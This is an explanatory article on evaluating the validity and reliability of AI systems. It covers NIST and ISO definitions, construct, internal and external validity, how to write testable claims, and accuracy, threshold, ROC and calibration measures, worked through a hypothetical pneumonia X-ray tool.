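# Validity and reliability of AI systems: how to test them alone, under new conditions and with people

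## What validity and reliability mean for an AI system

An AI system is valid if evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and reliable if it keeps performing as required, under given conditions, for a given time. Both terms are older than AI. Engineers apply them to machines and products, and psychologists apply them to tests and experiments, with slightly different meanings. People who evaluate AI systems borrow from both fields, sometimes within one document, so "the system is valid" can mean several things.

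Suppose a company has built a tool that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia, and the tool was right in 90% of the cases the company used in development. Even if the figure is correct, a hospital cannot tell from it whether the tool would be as accurate with the hospital's own patients and scanners, or whether it would give the same answer to the same image tomorrow. The hospital also cannot tell whether "right" meant that the patient had pneumonia or that a radiologist had written "pneumonia" in a report, or whether doctors diagnose better with the tool than without it.

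### The definitions

Much of the current vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) guides organisations that design, build, deploy or use AI. The third chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, takes its definitions of four terms from two international standards. ISO 9000:2015 defines vocabulary for quality management in any industry, and ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 defines vocabulary for trustworthiness.

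| Term | Definition | Source | Applied to the X-ray tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation | Confirmation, by objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements of a specific intended use | ISO 9000:2015 | Tests show that the tool finds pneumonia well enough to sort an emergency department's queue |
| Reliability | Ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 | The tool goes on doing so for the two years of the contract, on the hospital's scanners |
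| Accuracy | Closeness of a result to the true value, or to the value that people accept as true | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 | The tool's answers match the patients' real condition, or an expert panel's diagnosis |
| Robustness | Ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 | Performance holds up on portable scanners, or at another hospital |

(NIST introduces its definition of reliability as coming from "the same standard" as validation. The reference it prints is to TS 5723, so anyone who looks in ISO 9000 on the strength of that phrase has the wrong document.)

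An AI system can only be validated for a specific use. The X-ray tool could be valid for sorting a queue, where a doctor looks at every image within the hour, but not for deciding who goes home without seeing a doctor. The definition doesn't say who chooses the requirements, which is probably its main weakness, because a company can make its product easier to validate by setting low requirements.

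Reliability is how well a system performs under the conditions of expected use, over a period that NIST says can extend to the system's whole lifetime. Robustness is how well it performs when those conditions change, including in uses that nobody anticipated. In unanticipated uses, NIST also wants the system to behave in ways that keep potential harm to people small. NIST adds that accuracy and robustness can conflict. It gives no example, but engineers who tune the X-ray tool closely to one hospital's scanners may gain accuracy there and lose it everywhere else.

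### Why NIST puts "valid and reliable" at the base

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system and counts validity and reliability together as one of them. The other six are safety, security with resilience, accountability with transparency, explainability with interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check. NIST puts "valid and reliable" underneath the others in its diagram because it is a necessary condition of trustworthiness. NIST's stated reason is that systems that are inaccurate, unreliable or poor at generalising beyond their training data create risks and add to existing ones. The underlying idea is that most of the other characteristics describe how a system does its job and are worth little if it does not do the job. For example, an X-ray tool with excellent security and full documentation still harms patients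 if it misses their pneumonia.

Validity and reliability are necessary for trustworthiness but not sufficient. NIST also considers an accurate but opaque system undesirable. It accepts that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and it leaves that trade-off to the people who know the context. The layers also seem to overlap. If the hospital requires the tool to work equally well for men and women, fairness becomes part of validation. This seems a minor problem for the scheme, because the ISO definition admits any requirement for which someone can produce objective evidence.

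NIST sets out three requirements for measuring accuracy. First, measures should consider computational results, which an evaluator calculates by comparing the system's outputs with reference answers, with no user in the test. NIST's examples are the false positive rate (how often the tool flags a healthy patient) and the false negative rate (how often it misses a sick one). Second, measures should consider human-AI teaming, meaning the results that people and the system reach together. People with the tool may do better than people alone (augmentation), or better than both people alone and the tool alone (synergy). Third, measures should demonstrate external validity, which NIST describes as generalising beyond the training conditions. "Consider" is a weaker requirement than "demonstrate", since an evaluator can consider teaming without measuring anything. NIST also wants every accuracy figure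 accompanied by a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use, and by details of the method. The company's 90% figure meets a small part of the first requirement, though it does not separate missed patients from false alarms, and it does not address the other two.

### Construct, internal and external validity

The term "external validity" comes from psychology and social science, not engineering. Researchers in those fields often cannot directly observe what they want to measure. For example, they cannot inspect a person's anxiety and check a questionnaire against it. In their 1955 work on construct validity, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl worked out what could count as evidence in such cases. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that a theory posits and that test answers only reflect. In the 1960s Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley distinguished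 internal from external validity in experiments. In the 1970s Thomas Cook and Campbell added statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether the data show a relationship at all, and set out all four types together. William Shadish, Cook and Campbell refined that scheme in a 2002 book.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property its users say it measures. NIST's *Measure*, part of the online Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, warns about proxies for things developers cannot observe, such as hireability, honesty and the propensity to commit a crime. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) give an example from hiring. A model accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. An employer takes a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and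 rejects the applicant. But how long people stay also depends on working conditions and what other jobs are available, so the accurate forecast has not measured diligence. They contrast this with a more favourable case, detecting diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs in the eye, so there is a biological reason for the image to contain the information. Even there, they argue, good results support the claim that the system detects the disease but do not yet support using it to decide on referral or treatment.

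*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) raises the same question for language models by asking what would justify going from "the model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad" to "the model can reason". Do the problems cover enough of what people mean by reasoning (content validity)? Do the scores agree with, or predict, other accepted measures of reasoning (criterion validity)? Do the problems capture all components of reasoning and nothing else? A model could do well on the olympiad even if the answer to any of these questions is no.

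Internal validity is the degree to which a study supports its conclusion within the setting studied. Campbell and Stanley asked whether the treatment, and not something else, caused the difference in a particular experiment. Mukundan and colleagues explicitly use the term more broadly, to cover anything that could make a result misleading in its own setting, such as test answers that leak into the training data. Suppose that most of the pneumonia images in the company's collection came from one hospital, whose scanner leaves a mark in the corner of the picture. The tool could reach 90% by recognising the mark. Dividing the collection at random into training and test images would not expose the problem, because the mark would appear in both sets. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, which found evidence that models for detecting pneumonia could exploit information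 specific to a hospital. Internal validity in this sense does not require every feature a model relies on to cause the outcome. A doctor, for example, can diagnose a disease from a symptom, even though the symptom is an effect of the disease.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, inputs, settings and times other than those tested. According to Mukundan and colleagues, neither the size of a dataset nor its demographic balance establishes external validity; someone has to compare the patients, the prevalence of the disease and the measurement practices where the system was tested with those where it will be used. The comparison is even harder for a chatbot, because what a user types next depends partly on the system's last answer, so a fixed collection of past conversations can't determine what users will type.

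It is tempting to think that a high enough accuracy would make these distinctions unnecessary. It would not, and the reason is a matter of logic more than of sample size. Let O stand for everything that an evaluator can observe, recorded outcomes included, and Z for the hidden property of interest. The data can reveal at most the distribution p(o). A theory of how the hidden property relates to the observations is a conditional distribution q(z | o), and together they give

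p(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o).

Summing the right-hand side over all values of z gives p(o) for any q. Incompatible theories therefore fit the same observations equally well. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of disease case counts, which depend on both how many people are infected and what share of infections the authorities detect. With invented numbers, 100 recorded cases could mean 1,000 infections of which 10% were detected, or 200 of which half were. More case counts would never show which is true, but a different kind of evidence, such as a survey that tests people at random, would.

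For an engineer who follows ISO 9000, validation is about whether a product meets its requirements, while for a psychologist, validity is about how a score is interpreted. Either can therefore find validity where the other does not. If a language model does badly on a well-made test of reading comprehension, the psychologist calls the test valid and the engineer reports that the model has failed validation. The hiring model may satisfy the engineer by meeting a written requirement to predict retention within an agreed margin of error, while the psychologist objects to labelling its score "diligence" on the employer's screen.

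NIST uses both senses. It defines validation as engineers do, but its Playbook entry on validity consists largely of the psychologist's questions. Those questions also appear in NIST's newer draft guidance on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* that NIST asks evaluators to specify both the intended use of a measurement and the capability or construct behind it. No single test can cover all of this. Civitaas Insights' *Measuring What Matters* describes the practical procedure as a search for threats to validity, meaning ways in which a test's assumptions could be wrong.

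### Two senses of reliability

"Reliability" also has two meanings. ISO defines it as running as required, without failure, over a period. Psychologists use it to mean that a measurement gives the same result when repeated, or that two raters agree when they score the same answer. "Consistency" is the clearer word for the psychologists' meaning, and using it leaves "reliability" for the ISO meaning.

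Consistency does not guarantee correctness. Suppose a tool measures a 10 mm lung nodule four times and returns 14 mm each time. Another tool returns 4, 16, 7 and 13 mm for the same nodule. Its readings average exactly 10 mm, but each is off by at least 3 mm, and a doctor who runs the tool once gets only one of them. If the requirement is an error below 2 mm, both tools are unreliable in the ISO sense. A chatbot may be fully reliable even if it words its answer differently each time, provided that every version meets the requirement for that chatbot.

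NIST has changed its definition of reliability. *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a draft written while NIST was preparing the framework, called a model reliable if small changes in the input leave its output unchanged and if it is free from measurement bias. The draft likened this to construct validity and suggested measuring it with statistics such as Fleiss' kappa, which expresses how far several raters agree beyond chance. It matched accuracy to statistical conclusion validity and robustness to external validity. The framework published fifteen months later used the ISO definition, which requires a system to perform without failure for a given time interval. Documents from before and after January 2023 may therefore use the word differently.

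### What the rules require now

NIST released the framework on January 26, 2023, for voluntary use, according to its page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The agency is revising it. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which appear in the four definitions above. No revised version had appeared by early October 2026. The revised version may have another name, because a recent executive order directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

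The provision that matters most here is MEASURE 2.5, one of the numbered outcomes in the framework. It has two parts. The organisation demonstrates that the system it is about to deploy is valid and reliable, and it documents how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. In the Playbook entry NIST suggests how:

- define the operating conditions for which the validation is to hold;
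- establish ways to measure construct, internal and external validity;
- report the variance of the system with confidence intervals or similar methods;
- write down the assumptions that connect each proxy to the concept behind it;
- log any attempt to use the system outside its range of validity, and decide beforehand who gets an alert and what happens then.

For MEASURE 2.5, NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. This is hard to avoid in guidance for every sector, but it means two organisations can both follow the provision and hold their systems to very different standards.

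Mukundan and colleagues contrast NIST's recommendations with the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which makes the corresponding duties binding. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems, a legal class that includes many recruitment tools, to design them for an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and for consistent performance throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act does not set a number either; the appropriate level depends on what the system is for. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

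## Stating what the system is claimed to do, and under which conditions

An evaluator starts by writing down a claim that a test could refute. The claim has to name the system, the task, the users and cases, the required performance, and what happens if the system falls short. "The tool is right in 90% of cases" is too vague. If the hospital ran its own test and got 80%, the company could reply that the hospital had used the wrong scanner, the wrong patients or an old version of the software, because the claim specifies none of these. The table gives an invented example of a testable claim for the X-ray tool, next to wording that no test could refute.

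| Part of the claim | Entry for the X-ray tool | Wording that no test could refute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Version 3.2, alert threshold 0.4, images from the hospital's four listed scanners, result shown as a flag in the radiologists' worklist | "Our pneumonia AI" |
| Task | Move images that show pneumonia to the front of the emergency department's reading queue; a radiologist still reads every image | "Supports diagnosis" |
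| Users and cases | The radiologists on duty; adults whose emergency doctor ordered a frontal chest X-ray; no children and no patients on ventilators | "For clinical use" |
| Performance | For two years, the tool flags at least 90% of patients with pneumonia and at most 15% of the others, and radiologists read flagged images within 20 minutes. A panel of three radiologists decides who had pneumonia | "Over 90% accurate" |
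| If it fails | Before purchase: the hospital does not buy. In any later quarter: radiologists go back to reading in order of arrival until a corrected version passes the same test | "We monitor quality" |

Most of these entries are choices. A radiologist reads every image anyway, so a patient whom the tool misses waits in the ordinary queue, and the hospital may decide to accept missing one in ten. It could hardly accept that rate from a tool that decides who goes home. The 15% limit is meant to prevent the tool from flagging most healthy patients, which would put nearly everyone at the front of the queue. Mukundan and colleagues argue that no accuracy threshold establishes validity for all uses, so the assessor has to justify the required evidence by how severe the errors are, who bears them, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the alternatives are. They also want the standard fixed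 before testing where feasible, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a threshold that the system passes.

The entry for cases should be a rule that two people would apply in the same way. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A group of employment lawyers in Ontario wants a research assistant built on a language model, and authorises it for two questions only: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee is likely to be due. Requests must be in English, concern Ontario law and contain the relevant dates and facts. Requests that raise a novel constitutional issue are excluded. A broader entry such as "legal research" would not tell testers which requests to sample.

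### Fixing the system first

Suppose a language model scores 62% on a benchmark of interactive puzzles and, on the same day, 99% on the same puzzles. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that presents the task to the model and passes its moves back. The 62% came from a plain harness that the testers use for every company's models, and the 99% from a harness with features that the model's developer designed to manage context, the information available to the model during a long task.

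Both scores are correct, but they are for different systems. A buyer comparing models from several companies should use the 62%, because the other models ran on the same harness. The 99% is more relevant to a buyer who will run the model with the developer's own features, at least for tasks that resemble the puzzles. A claim that names only the model omits a component that raised the score by 37 percentage points.

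Readers can rarely make this distinction from published scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting was missing. These settings include the prompt template, the limit on the length of the answer, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers had filled in 0.0% of these fields and the outside parties 16.6%. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Disagreements could be noticed only where several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 51.9% of those groups the scores diverged beyond a 5% threshold. These groups are a small and perhaps untypical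 part of the collection.

An application built around a language model has many parts to specify. Reynolds's lawyers would have to record the model build, the index of the legal database, the retrieval settings, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every request), the drafting template, the component that checks citations, and the instructions to the lawyer who reviews the memo. Changing any of these makes it a different system, even if the product keeps its name. The X-ray tool is simpler, but moving its alert threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 would still change both error rates, even with the same model. A hospital that cannot stop the company from updating the software can at least write down which changes require a new test.

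### Checking that the score measures what the claim names

Once the system is fixed, the evaluator can examine construct validity by finding out how the reference answers were produced, whose outcomes are missing from them, and what else could affect the score. If the company took its reference answers from old radiology reports, for example, the tool has learned to predict what radiologists wrote. A patient whose pneumonia was found at another hospital two days later counts as healthy in the data, so a tool would lose a point for correctly flagging that patient's image.

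In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, but the health systems treated its predictions as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so the health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

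The cost records were sound, and forecasting costs more accurately would not have helped. The researchers exposed the problem by directly comparing the health of patients from different groups who had equal scores. An evaluator can run the same check wherever a second measure of the property exists, even if it is too expensive to collect for more than a sample. For the X-ray tool, the second measure could be a CT scan or the patient's condition a week later.

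Language-model benchmarks have the same weakness on a larger scale. In a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found recurring problems in how the creators defined what they wanted to measure, chose the tasks and scored the answers, and they made eight recommendations for better design. A review of published papers can show that a score is poorly justified without showing that the score is misleading. It also provides little evidence about the private tests that companies run. Still, the review gives buyers good reason not to assume that a benchmark's name describes its content.

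A name can also be too broad even when it fits the results. Reynolds, drawing on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, points out that benchmark results, like disease case counts, fit rival accounts. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with all the necessary materials. Its score fits "general legal reasoning" and "answering legal questions when someone supplies the materials" equally well. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only when the model has to find the current law itself. It is safer to use the narrower description in the claim and to widen it only after the model passes a test that could have shown the broader description to be wrong.

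Broad terms of praise, such as "high-quality", also need to be made specific. Mukundan and colleagues note that a language model summarizing clinical notes may turn "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy" in a sentence that still reads well. They cite Williams and colleagues (2025), who evaluated summaries that GPT-4 wrote for 100 emergency-department visits. 42% of the summaries contained invented content and 47% had clinically relevant omissions, although the average potential harm was low. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates may well have changed. But a hospital that had claimed only "high-quality summaries" could have scored them for fluency without checking for omissions.

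### Why sound steps may not add up

The written claim is about a use, whereas most available evidence is about something narrower. A typical argument runs from a benchmark score to a general capability, from there to the performance of a product, and from there to the quality of work that a person has reviewed. Automated benchmarks suit only part of that route. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST's draft guidance on them notes that they work best for structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and less well where people take part. So evaluators combine benchmarks with other studies, and Reynolds's point is that the combination can fail even if every study in it is sound. In symbols, where C₁ and C₂ are two inferences and "Warr" means that the evidence is good enough for the declared use,

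Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

the last term being the inference that runs C₁ first and C₂ after it.

The two inferences can both be sound and still miss a common failure. Reynolds imagines a model that correctly answers 90% of legal questions with supplied materials, and lawyers who catch 99% of the fabricated citations in an application's drafts. Both figures can be true while 20% of the finished memos are defective because the application overlooked a controlling case. The benchmark did not test searching, and the lawyers were checking for invented cases, not missing ones. Something similar has happened with commercial legal research tools, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because they retrieve text from an authoritative database. Magesh and colleagues (2025), whom Reynolds cites, measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for tools from both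 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and incomplete answers on more than 60% for the Thomson Reuters tool.

To catch such gaps, Reynolds proposes describing the start and end of each inference by the same five fields: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. If any field differs between the end of one inference and the start of the next, the evaluator needs separate evidence to cover the difference. Comparing the fields is mostly clerical work. Someone who knows no law can still see that "answers to supplied questions" and "fabricated citations in drafts" are different outcomes.

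The other failure survives this comparison. Let B be a system's benchmark result, D whether a draft has a defect, and Z whether the final memo still has one after review. The probability of a defective memo is

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B).

A study of drafts supplies the last factor. A study of reviewers usually supplies P(Z | D), averaged over all systems, but the formula requires P(Z | D, B). The two are interchangeable if the benchmark result adds no information about review once the evaluator knows the state of the draft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective drafts in 100 and the lower-scoring system produces 30. Reviewers catch 36 of these 40 defects, or 90%. Applying that average to each system predicts 1 defective memo per 100 after review for the higher-scoring system and 3 for the other. But suppose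 that reviewers catch only 6 of the higher-scoring system's 10 defects, because most are omissions, and all 30 of the lower-scoring system's, because they are crude inventions. Then 4 defective memos per 100 remain for the higher-scoring system and none for the other. The firm would buy the wrong system even though both studies were accurate and covered the same drafts.

Finding this second kind of failure requires knowledge of the work, because someone has to suspect that the type of defect matters. It also requires detail that the original study may have lost by averaging its data. Reynolds acknowledges that evaluators can already do all this with an existing approach, in which they set out a score's interpretation and use as an argument and test its assumptions. The audit adds a routine for checking the links between pieces of evidence, which is useful when a developer, a university and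 a hospital have each produced one piece.

An organisation can often avoid the chain. If the hospital runs version 3.2 on a sample of its own patients and measures what the claim requires, it doesn't need to know whether the company's 90% carries over. Reynolds calls this replacement and considers it often preferable. But the local study would not confirm the company's benchmark, because with only one version in the test, the benchmark score is the same for everyone and cannot explain which patients the tool misses.

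### Two procedures for building the argument

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method with which an organisation designs its own assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The finished assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST announced the draft on August 7, and the period for comments closed on October 6. The risk consultant Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages:

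1. Articulate and organise: the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct.
3. Apply and measure.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: the organisation interprets the results so that they can inform a decision.

The order of the four stages matters more than their names. The hospital would first write that it wants patients with pneumonia to wait less, and then choose what to measure. If it began with the measures already available, it would probably choose the company's accuracy figure. Marks reports that the draft also cites Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target, and recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real settings. He welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests. The drawback is that the organisation judges for itself which objectives,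 measures and results are good enough, so a company could set a modest objective and then test it rigorously.

The Validity Case that Mukundan and colleagues propose is more demanding, because they designed it for regulators and for decisions that affect people's rights or opportunities. An institution has to answer seven questions about each claim it relies on. For the X-ray tool they would come out roughly as follows:

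- What is the claim? The hospital gives the entries in the table above.
- Do the data bear that meaning? It explains who decided which patients had pneumonia, and whose outcomes are missing.
- What could undermine the inference? It looks for shortcuts, such as a mark that one scanner leaves on its images.
- Why does the evidence apply here? It compares its own patients and workflow with those in the company's test.
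- How much reliance is justified? Sorting a queue, but not sending anyone home.
- Who answers a challenge? It names people at the company and the hospital, and an assessor who can examine the evidence.
- When must reliance change? It lists the events that require a new test, such as a new model or patient population, and names someone who can switch the tool off.

The assessor then reaches one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution reformulates or withdraws it. If the evidence is insufficient, the institution collects more, narrows the use or waits. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may proceed with only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution suspends the affected use and reconsiders past decisions. For the hiring model that forecasts how long people will stay, the assessor would make the employer withdraw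 the word "diligence" everywhere, including from the reasons it gives to applicants. The employer would also have to wait before automatically rejecting applicants with low scores, because it had validated the forecast only on people it had already hired and nobody had shown that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment.

The Validity Case specifies who must justify what, and what follows if they cannot. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so two competent assessors could easily disagree about the same tool. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal's effectiveness still needs empirical evaluation, and they list consistency between assessors as one thing to study. They also warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.

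## Computing accuracy and error rates

For the hospital's claim to hold, the X-ray tool must flag at least 90% of patients with pneumonia and at most 15% of patients without it. An evaluator checks this by running the tool on patients whom the panel of radiologists has already diagnosed and comparing its answers with the panel's. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the tool correctly classifies 90% of them and 90% of the rest.

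### The error table

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool flags the image | 90 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) | 180 |
| Tool does not flag it | 10 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual rates can be calculated from these four counts. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation for a group in which only 20 of 1,000 patients are ill.

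| Measure | Formula | 100 ill | 20 ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 10% | 10% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (TN + FP) | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value, or precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 of 180, or 50% | 18 of 116, or 15.5% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 98.8% | 99.8% |
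| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 90% | 90% |

The tool stays within both limits in either group, and neither error rate has changed. Yet half of its flags are right in one group and fewer than one in six in the other, because 980 patients without pneumonia produce many more false alarms than 20 ill patients produce correct flags. If π is the prevalence, the share of patients who are ill, then

positive predictive value = sensitivity · π / [sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)].

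Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider the predictive values more relevant in the clinic than sensitivity. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the tool flags, but when the tool gives its result, the doctor doesn't yet know who is ill, only whether the tool has flagged the image.

Accuracy is the least informative measure in the table. A tool that never flagged anyone would match the 90% in the first group and beat it in the second, with 98%. The company's original figure could therefore have come from a tool that finds no pneumonia at all, if one in ten of the development cases was ill.

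Predictive values from a test with many ill patients do not apply to ordinary use. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compares an AI system with an emergency physician on patients who had all also had a CT scan, and each abnormality was present in 7.1% to 27.1% of them. The abnormalities would be less common among unselected emergency patients, so a smaller share of flags would be correct. An evaluator can estimate predictive values for ordinary use without following up every patient, but only by assuming a prevalence. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* takes its sensitivity from 1,282 patients with confirmed cancer and assumes that 1% of 13,802 X-rays from general referrals show cancer. If the true figure were 0.5%, the share of correct flags would be about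 half as large.

### Choosing the threshold by the cost of each error

All these rates hold for one alert threshold. The tool gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital flags images that score at least 0.4. A lower threshold would find more pneumonia and raise more false alarms. Suppose that the score p is the real probability that the patient is ill, that B is the benefit of flagging an ill patient, and that H is the harm of flagging a healthy one. A flag then does more good than harm if

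p · B > (1 − p) · H, or p > H / (H + B).

A hospital that considers a missed pneumonia nine times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold at 0.1. A threshold of 0.4 implies that a missed case is only 1.5 times as bad, which may be reasonable if a radiologist reads every image anyway.

Van Calster and colleagues apply this reasoning to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. A threshold of 10% is commonly recommended, but clinicians from different countries gave values from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chooses 5% would accept up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while one who chooses 40% would accept up to three for every two necessary ones. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the popular shortcut of picking the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity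 and specificity, because it treats the two as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine.

They recommend a measure called net benefit, which deducts false alarms from correct flags at the rate that the threshold t implies:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) · t / (1 − t).

In a test on 894 women, ADNEX at the 10% threshold flagged 414 of the 434 with cancer and 164 of the 460 without. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) · (1/9), or 0.44. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have a net benefit of 0.43, so using the model is slightly better. The model spares 296 women an unnecessary operation but misses 20 cancers. At the 10% threshold, one detected cancer is worth nine unnecessary operations, so sparing 296 women is worth about 33 detected cancers, which outweighs the 20 missed.

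Results from real chest X-ray software show how misleading accuracy can be when a hospital picks a threshold. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) ran one system on a year of X-rays from a university hospital in Munich. A radiologist read 200 of the outpatient images, and 23.5% of them showed a consolidation (an area of filled-in lung) that suggested pneumonia. The last column covers all 3,619 outpatient images from that year.

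| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Outpatient images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.185 (vendor's default) | 53.2% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 18.2% |
| 0.090 | 80.9% | 68.0% | 71.0% | 40.3% |
| 0.044 | 97.9% | 29.4% | 45.5% | 69.9% |

A hospital that went by accuracy would keep the vendor's default threshold, which misses nearly half of the suspected pneumonias. Software that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 76.5%, only 2.5 points below the default's. Rudolph and colleagues arrived at the threshold of 0.044 with a rule they devised, which lowers the threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity adds more than one point to the share of images flagged. They regard the result as the upper limit of what anyone could justify. The rule is easy to automate, but it does not account for how bad each error is, and a tool that flags 70% of outpatients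 would be little help in sorting a queue.

### The ROC curve

An evaluator who has not chosen a threshold can compare tools across all thresholds. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and ADNEX reached 0.91.

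The AUROC depends only on how the tool ranks patients. If a software error divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, although no woman would reach the 10% threshold and the recommendation for all of them would be conservative surgery. The AUROC also doesn't account for how harmful each type of error is, so no AUROC, however high, proves that a model is useful.

Van Calster and colleagues seem right that the AUROC correctly measures ranking at any prevalence, and that the mistake is to read it as a measure of usefulness. They disagree with researchers who call it misleading for rare diseases because a tool can have a high AUROC while most of its flags are wrong. The usual substitutes are worse. One is F1, the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, which ignores the healthy patients whom the tool correctly does not flag. Of the 32 measures they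 reviewed, only F1 fails both of their tests. It mixes statistical performance with usefulness without properly weighing the errors, and a model with wrong probabilities can have a higher expected F1 than the correct model.

### Calibration

The threshold formula above assumes that a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance of illness. A tool is calibrated if its scores match the observed rates across its range, so that about 10 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.1 are ill, and about 60 of every 100 with a score of 0.6. Evaluators check this with a calibration plot, which shows the observed share of ill patients against the predicted probability. ADNEX's probabilities for the 894 women added up to about 353 expected cancers, but 434 of them had cancer, so the model underestimated their risk even though it ranked them well.

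Van Calster and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities to fit these women. The ranking stayed the same and calibration improved, but most summary measures based on the error table, such as accuracy, got markedly worse. Someone who judged the model by its accuracy would therefore have rejected the correction. The adjusted probabilities were higher, so more women passed the 10% threshold, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity.

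The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 proposal for checking weather forecasts, combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that gives the correct probabilities has the best possible expected score. But the scale depends on prevalence. A model that gives everyone the average risk π scores π(1 − π), which is 0.25 if half the patients are ill and 0.09 if a tenth are. (Van Calster and colleagues give 0.09 for a prevalence of 0.01, evidently meaning 0.10.) For this reason, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* restricts comparisons to models tested on the same population. It adds that a low score does not prove good calibration.

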